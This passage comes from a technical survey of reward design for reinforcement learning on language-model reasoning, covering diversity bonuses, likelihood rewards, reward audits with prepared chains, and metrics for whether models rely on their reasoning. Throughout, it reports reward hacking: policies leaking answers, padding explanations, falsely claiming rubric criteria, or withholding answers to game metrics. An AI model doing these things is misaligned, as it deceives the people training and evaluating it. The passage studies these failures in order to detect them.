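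The earliest results make the method look better than it is, because some runs failed to improve and the researchers reported the best of four. Reinforcement learning also helped less on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning increased its benefit on those problems much more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters. Good coverage therefore seems to depend more on relevant pretraining data than on early reinforcement learning.

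Training can combine imitation with exploration. Bansal and colleagues averaged the updates from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at every step. Their method had the highest pass@32 of those that used one worked solution per question, but a lower pass@1. Zhang, Neubig and Yue added a stage of ordinary next-token training on problems near the model's limit. With the same total compute, this beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on their hardest problems. Both studies used only math problems with checkable answers.

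### Diversity bonuses

A diversity bonus rewards answers for differing from others in their group, and researchers have tested it directly on free-form writing. Darling, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, uses a trained classifier to decide which answers mean the same. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Suppose the first two of four explanations make the same argument:

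| Answer | Quality | Share that differs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |

The third answer now ranks first, while the weak fourth answer stays last despite being different. But a unique answer of quality 0.65 would also rank above the two best answers.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with a reward model scoring quality. Judges then compared the answers, and a test called NoveltyBench counted how many samples for the same prompt differed in meaning:

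| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Darling also omits that division, so the third row is the fair comparison. Against that row, the bonus restored the variety that training had removed, but most of the gain in quality came from dropping the division. On competition mathematics, training Qwen3-4B-Base with Darling instead of GRPO raised pass@1 from 23.4% to 26.9% and pass@128 from 53.4% to 61.0%. Rewarding unusual word sequences instead of different meanings lowered pass@1, because the policy learned to switch languages or comment on the difficulty of the problem.

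DARL, which Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, developed separately, adds a bonus to RLPR's likelihood reward. Let $r^\star$ be the average per-token probability of the reference answer after a chain, and $r$ that of the policy's own answer. With $\Delta = \max(r^\star - r,\, 0)$, the reward is

$$R = (1-\beta)\,r^\star + \beta\,\Delta\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta \leq r^\star/\gamma\}$$

The default settings are $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 10$. If $r^\star$ is 0.80, an answer with $r = 0.75$ earns a bonus, but one with $r = 0.60$ doesn't. The idea is that an answer only slightly less probable than the reference is probably a rewording of it, though a wrong explanation that swaps "laminar" and "turbulent" could have a similar probability.

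DARL used RLPR's training questions, which have reference answers, and its tests included WritingBench, where a trained critic model grades free-form writing. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on that test, on English logic puzzles and on HumanEval+, a coding test:

| Training | Logic puzzles | HumanEval+ | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR, in the main comparison | 31.9 | 59.1 | 67.5 |
| DARL with the bonus switched off | 42.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
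| DARL | 43.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 |

DARL kept most of its lead over RLPR on logic and code without the bonus, so something else in the setup must have produced most of that lead. The bonus may account for the 3.4 points on writing. For Llama 3.1 8B, RLPR lowered the writing score from 66.3 to 53.5, while DARL raised it to 71.6. There was no run of DARL without the bonus on this model for comparison.

Another reason for caution is that the bonus is so small. At the default settings it is at most a thousandth of $r^\star$, or 0.0008 in the example. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could magnify it, but only in groups whose rewards are otherwise nearly equal. Before relying on DARL, a designer should repeat the comparison with the bonus switched off, using several random seeds.

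## Checking the reward before training and the reasoning after it

A designer can test a reward before training by using it to score reasoning chains of known quality. This takes far less compute than a training run and can reveal that the reward favors the wrong chains.

### Five chains for every question

For each of about 100 questions, the designer prepares:

1. a good chain, whose argument is sound and leads to the reference answer
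2. a bad chain, which is fluent and on topic but wrong
3. an empty chain
4. a good chain for a different question
5. a chain that simply states the reference answer.

Whoever writes the good chains should not see the reference answers. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), models that could see the answer stated it in the first fifth of the chain 45 to 49% of the time, compared with about 36% when they could not. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) offers useful recipes for bad chains, such as confidently giving a wrong answer that rests on a subtle error, or discussing the topic authoritatively without ever giving the requested answer.

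Suppose the reference answer to the question about flow in a tube is 100 tokens long. The first reward below is the plain log-probability. The second is the log-probability after the program deletes from the chain any run of eight or more words that also occurs in the reference answer.

| Chain | Log-probability | Log-probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −80 | −84 |
| Bad, with "laminar" and "turbulent" swapped | −108 | −108 |
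| Empty | −100 | −100 |
| From the question about boric acid | −112 | −112 |
| States the reference answer | −5 | −100 |

The first reward fails because it scores the leaked answer 75 higher than the good chain. The second reward passes because it treats the leaked answer like an empty chain and ranks the good chain first. But deletion doesn't catch paraphrases, so the designer should also test a leaked answer in different words.

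A policy that can guess the answer can earn a high likelihood reward by writing its guess in the chain without any argument, even if its prompt contains no hints. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) detects leaks in reworded questions by measuring how much the rewording lowers a separate model's perplexity on the answer. Applied to a whole chain, this test would also flag good reasoning, which is supposed to make the answer easier to predict. The test is more informative when applied to the opening sentences, before the chain has derived anything.

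Penalizing a chain for leaking the answer can lower accuracy. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 reward functions for the school math problems in GSM8K. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with each one, added to three fixed rewards for format and correctness. One function gave −1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the chain and +1 otherwise. The policy learned to avoid the right number while reasoning and then guessed, so its accuracy was 5.5%, against 43.8% with the fixed rewards alone. The five-chain test would have revealed this problem, because a good chain that ends with the answer scores below a wrong one. Deleting the answer before scoring is safer because stating it then doesn't affect the chain's score.

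The best of the 50 functions checked only form, giving +3 to any chain with at least three lines, and accuracy reached 64.9%. Alone, it would fail the test, because three lines of nonsense would earn as much as a sound argument. It could help here because the fixed rewards checked the answer. Ahmadi and colleagues looked for padding and found that correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic, which rules out only the crudest padding. They also ranked the functions on the same test questions they used to report results, which biases the winner's reported accuracy upward. A reward for form is riskier for free-form answers because there is no exact check of the answer to outweigh it.

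### Ranking, spread and length

Selection error measures how well the reward ranks chains in this test. It is the share of pairs in which the reward gives the worse text a higher score, with ties counting as half. If the good chain should score higher than each of the other four, the first reward in the table has a selection error of 25% and the second has none. The designer should also check each type of bad chain separately, because a policy can exploit a single weakness even when the reward ranks chains well on average.

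*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this number predicts what happens in training. Models had to name the features of a request that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. The rules are a short program, so the researchers could compute the true reasons and score every explanation exactly. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with deliberately flawed rewards. The model's true score before training was 0.73. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

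| What the reward measures | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| The exact score, with similar features merged | 3.0% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| The exact score, misreading 5% of features | 4.3% | 0.82 |
| The score as read by a language-model judge | 9.0% | 0.87 |
| Whether the explanation names the true reasons | 13.2% | 0.69 |
| The exact score, misreading 15% of features | 14.3% | 0.68, 0.65 |
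| Whether the named features settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| The exact score, misreading 30% of features | 30.8% | 0.64 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 50.4% | 0.71 |

The judge's selection error is measured on a separate set of cases. Rewards with errors of 9% or less worked roughly as well as the exact score, while those with errors above 13% left the model worse than it started. Two of the harmful rewards did not penalize irrelevant features, so the policy padded its explanations with them. In one run, the reward reached 0.94 on new cases while the true score was 0.67. The reward for the right decision alone had the highest selection error but did less damage, because nearly every response soon got the decision right. Responses then received the same reward, and 137 of 150 updates gave the model no learning signal.

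For the same selection error and share of useful updates, rewards that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. The damage also varied by setup. The reward based on whether the named features settled the decision did 0.22 points of damage in the original setup, but only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten runs with different software and models. Selection error can therefore serve as a warning, but 9% is not a general threshold. Free-form answers also have no exact score, so people or a much stronger judge must decide which chain is better.

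*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an audit of code rewards, gives similar support. It sampled 16 programs per task before training and scored how easily wrong ones passed the tests. This score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the reward that wrong programs later earned in training.

A reward can rank every chain correctly and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a lower bound on the time $T$ that policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount:

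$$T = \Omega\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}R(x,y)\right]^{-1/3}\right)$$

The variance is the spread of rewards among the starting policy's outputs $y$ for the same question. Suppose one reward gives two equally likely outputs 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rewards rank the outputs correctly, but the second has 1/1,600 of the variance, so its bound is about 12 times as high. Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward can separate one model's outputs well and another's badly. The designer should therefore score the prepared chains and also measure the spread on eight or more chains per question from the policy they plan to train.

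Some of that spread may be noise. With a judge, the designer can grade the same answer several times and compare the variation in its scores with the differences in score between answers. With a likelihood reward, they can reword the reference answer and check whether the reasoning chains still rank in the same order.

The last measurement is the correlation between reward and chain length, computed within each question and then averaged across questions. A clearly negative value is a warning sign of reasoning collapse, and a clearly positive one is a warning sign of padding.

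### When long chains all score alike

The spread of a likelihood reward may also depend on the length of the reasoning chain. Kao and colleagues sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B-Base for each of 128 MMLU-Pro questions and 128 GPQA-Diamond questions. As chains got longer, the reference answer's probability varied less within a question. It also differed less between chains that ended correctly and those that ended incorrectly. They call this effect posterior concentration.

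Their explanation starts from an identity:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z) = \log \pi_\theta(z, a^\star \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$$

Long texts of the same length from the same model tend to have similar average log-probabilities per token. Kao and colleagues therefore write the negative log-probability of an $n$-token text as its expected value $H_n$ plus a residual $\epsilon_n$. For a chain of $n$ tokens and a reference answer of $m$ tokens,

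$$\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z) = -(H_{n+m} - H_n) + (\epsilon_n - \epsilon_{n+m})$$

The first bracket depends only on the question and the two lengths. It provably differs little between chains of similar length, for almost all large $n$, if the average entropy per token eventually stops rising. If the residual terms of different chains also become equal, every long chain makes the reference answer about equally probable.

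The argument depends mostly on that second condition. For two chains of the same length, the first bracket cancels exactly, so their rewards differ only by the difference between their residual terms. Assuming that this difference vanishes amounts to assuming the conclusion. The earlier results behind the assumption concern averages per token, and in a 1,000-token text an average deviation of 0.01 adds up to 10, a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Those results also concern text that the model wrote itself, whereas the reference answer comes from the dataset. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established when the condition holds.

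The measurements are better evidence than the theory, but they may reflect question difficulty rather than chain length. Hard questions tend to produce long chains, so the groups with long chains may score alike because the model rarely solves those questions. Comparing short and long chains for the same question would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

The proposed remedy, RLCPR, adds two parts to RLPR's likelihood reward. Before sampling chains, it measures how uncertain the model is about a short direct answer and discards more of the uncertain questions, because these more often produced groups with similar rewards. When all the chains in a group are long and their rewards are close, it also penalizes the longer ones. Kao and colleagues tested the parts separately:

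| Version | MATH-500 | Minerva | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 78.9% | 57.8% | 14.4% |
| Length penalty | 79.5% | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Question filter | 76.9% | 56.6% | 14.6% |
| Both | 82.9% | 64.5% | 16.3% |

Across seven tests, RLCPR averaged 58.0% and RLPR 56.2%. After 320 steps, RLCPR had generated 62% fewer tokens. But its score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 43.4% to 40.7%, perhaps because the method favors questions the model is already sure about. Applying the penalty from the start, instead of after 160 steps, cut accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 61.1% to 52.5%.

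All these tests use short answers. When answers are long, likelihood rewards already favor short reasoning chains, so adding a length penalty could speed up reasoning collapse. A designer who finds concentration with long answers should first try a reward that gives more weight to the tokens that depend on reasoning.

### Testing whether the model uses its reasoning

After training, a model may give better answers without relying on the chains it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this by cutting the chain short. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's own final answer after the first $k$ tokens of the chain, and $p_T$ its probability after the whole chain. The causal importance of the reasoning is

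$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. If the answer's probability at four points is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, CIR is 0.36 with base-2 logarithms. If the probabilities are 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90, CIR is below 0.001, because the model was likely to give its answer almost from the start.

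Their second measure, sufficiency, is whether someone else could follow the chain. The program removes the final answer, and a separate model follows the remaining steps twice, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. Two replies of "no answer found" would also match, so a designer should count them as failures. Even then the measure is lenient, because a chain can skip steps and still lead to one answer.

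Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B separately on 40 tasks with rule-based rewards for the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. They then trained the model to answer the same tasks directly. Compared with the models trained to answer directly, those trained to reason were on average 5 points less accurate on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15 and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. This comparison is strong evidence that low scores identify reasoning the model doesn't need.

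On the most difficult MATH problems, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Rewarding the answer can therefore produce useful reasoning, but not reliably.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they briefly fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's reasoning chains, without the answers, before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks with low scores, 64 example chains raised final causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Larger sets of examples also improved accuracy. In the second, they added one of the two measures to the reward. Rewarding either measure generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. To check whether the policy had raised sufficiency by copying the question into the chain, they removed paraphrases of the question before scoring,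 and the gain remained.

A policy could still game causal importance when it is part of the reward by writing filler and withholding its answer until the last line, which would keep $p_k$ low for most of the chain. Length cannot replace either measure, although it correlated with both in the 1.5B model, at 0.70 for causal importance and 0.59 for sufficiency.

Causal importance and sufficiency both need changes for free-form answers. Any particular paragraph has a negligible probability after any part of the chain, so the formula for causal importance would give nearly zero. A designer could instead have the model write an answer after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the chain, and have an independent judge compare the answers without knowing how much of the chain preceded each one. An answer written after a chain from another question is a useful control. For sufficiency, the judge has to decide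 whether two answers agree in meaning.

Testing the trained model without its chain of thought can understate the value of reasoning, because the model can still reason within its answer, especially a long one. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that much of the improvement models show when instructed not to think comes from reusing reasoning behavior they learned for thinking. Training a separate model to answer directly, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

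### Outcome measures that mislead

The likelihood of a text can rise while its quality falls. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gave a bonus to responses that a frozen model found probable, provided they passed a verifier. The average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and became repetitive. The bonus was based on the likelihood of the policy's own response, but the likelihood of a reference answer does not directly measure quality either.

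Scores from the training judge can mislead, since the policy may have learned to exploit that judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) checked for this by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and having GPT-4o grade the new responses. With one fine-tuned verifier, the training reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged after about 450 iterations. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained with rubrics increasingly claimed to have met the criteria without giving the required explanation. The researchers regraded its answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion about content.

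The decoding method can also change the comparison. Greedy decoding doesn't show how much probability a model gives to wrong answers, so two models can score the same with greedy decoding but score far apart with sampling. A report should give both scores, along with grades from an independent judge and, for a subset of the answers, from humans.

### Separating the reward from elicitation

Even a real improvement may owe little to the reward's design. Training may only sharpen the model's existing answers, an effect also called elicitation. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, separates the two by comparing an untrained model with three trained ones. The first gets random rewards, the second gets rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and the third gets rewards for correct answers. The total gain in accuracy then splits into three steps. The step from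 no training to random rewards is the effect of training on noise, the step from random rewards to agreement is elicitation, and the step from agreement to correct answers is what knowing those answers adds. Gao trained two small models on GSM8K in this way:

| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44% | 50% |
| Random | 44% | 48% |
| Agreement with the majority | 48% | 46% |
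| Correct answers | 58% | 52% |

For Qwen, correct rewards beat random ones by 14 points, but agreement alone accounted for four of those points. For Llama, agreement lowered accuracy by two points, and correct rewards then added six. The evaluation had 50 problems, so a two-point difference is a single problem, and the table is more useful as an example of the method than as a measurement of the effects.

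Most of Gao's evidence comes from a simulator. When the model's most common answer was right on 80% of problems, elicitation accounted for 11.6 of the 12.2 points separating random from correct rewards. When it was right on only 20%, elicitation lowered performance by 7.6 points. Gao's "re-audits" of two published results are also simulator runs, with settings chosen to resemble the original models.

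Free-form answers need different control runs. Training with a reward for format alone shows how much of the improvement comes from presentation. Another run can use a likelihood reward based on the reference answer to a different question of the same kind, which keeps the dataset's style but removes the relevant content. If this reward improves the answers nearly as much as the proper one, the model has mostly learned style. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers shows how much imitation achieves without any reward. All the runs should use the same questions, the same number of updates and several random seeds.

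### Signs to watch during training

The average reward doesn't show whether a policy is improving or exploiting the reward. Response length gives some warning, since responses can become too short or too long. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO, and in another version they grew without limit when the researchers removed a length penalty. But padding doesn't always make responses longer. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' padded runs, the number of features named per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 while the length fell from 65 words to 57.

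| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but independent grades don't | The policy is exploiting the reward | Read the answers on which the two graders differ most |
| Chains shrink towards nothing | Shorter chains score higher | Correlation with length within each question |
| Answers make more claims, and more of them are wrong or irrelevant | The reward doesn't penalize errors or padding | Score an answer before and after adding false claims |
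| Most groups have equal rewards | The reward has reached its maximum, or every chain fails | Whether the tied scores are high or low |
| Spread falls as chains lengthen | Posterior concentration, or harder questions | Short and long chains for the same question |
| Rewards vary but independent grades barely improve | Noise in the reward | Grade the same answers again |
| Phrases repeat and wording becomes uniform | The reward favors predictable text | Share of distinct word pairs |
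| The answer is already probable early in the chain | A leaked answer, or reasoning the model doesn't need | Opening sentences, and a model trained to answer directly |

The designer should also rescore the five prepared chains at each checkpoint, because a likelihood reward that passed at the start can fail once the scoring model has changed. If the good chain no longer scores higher than the empty one, the model may have learned to predict the reference answer without reasoning.
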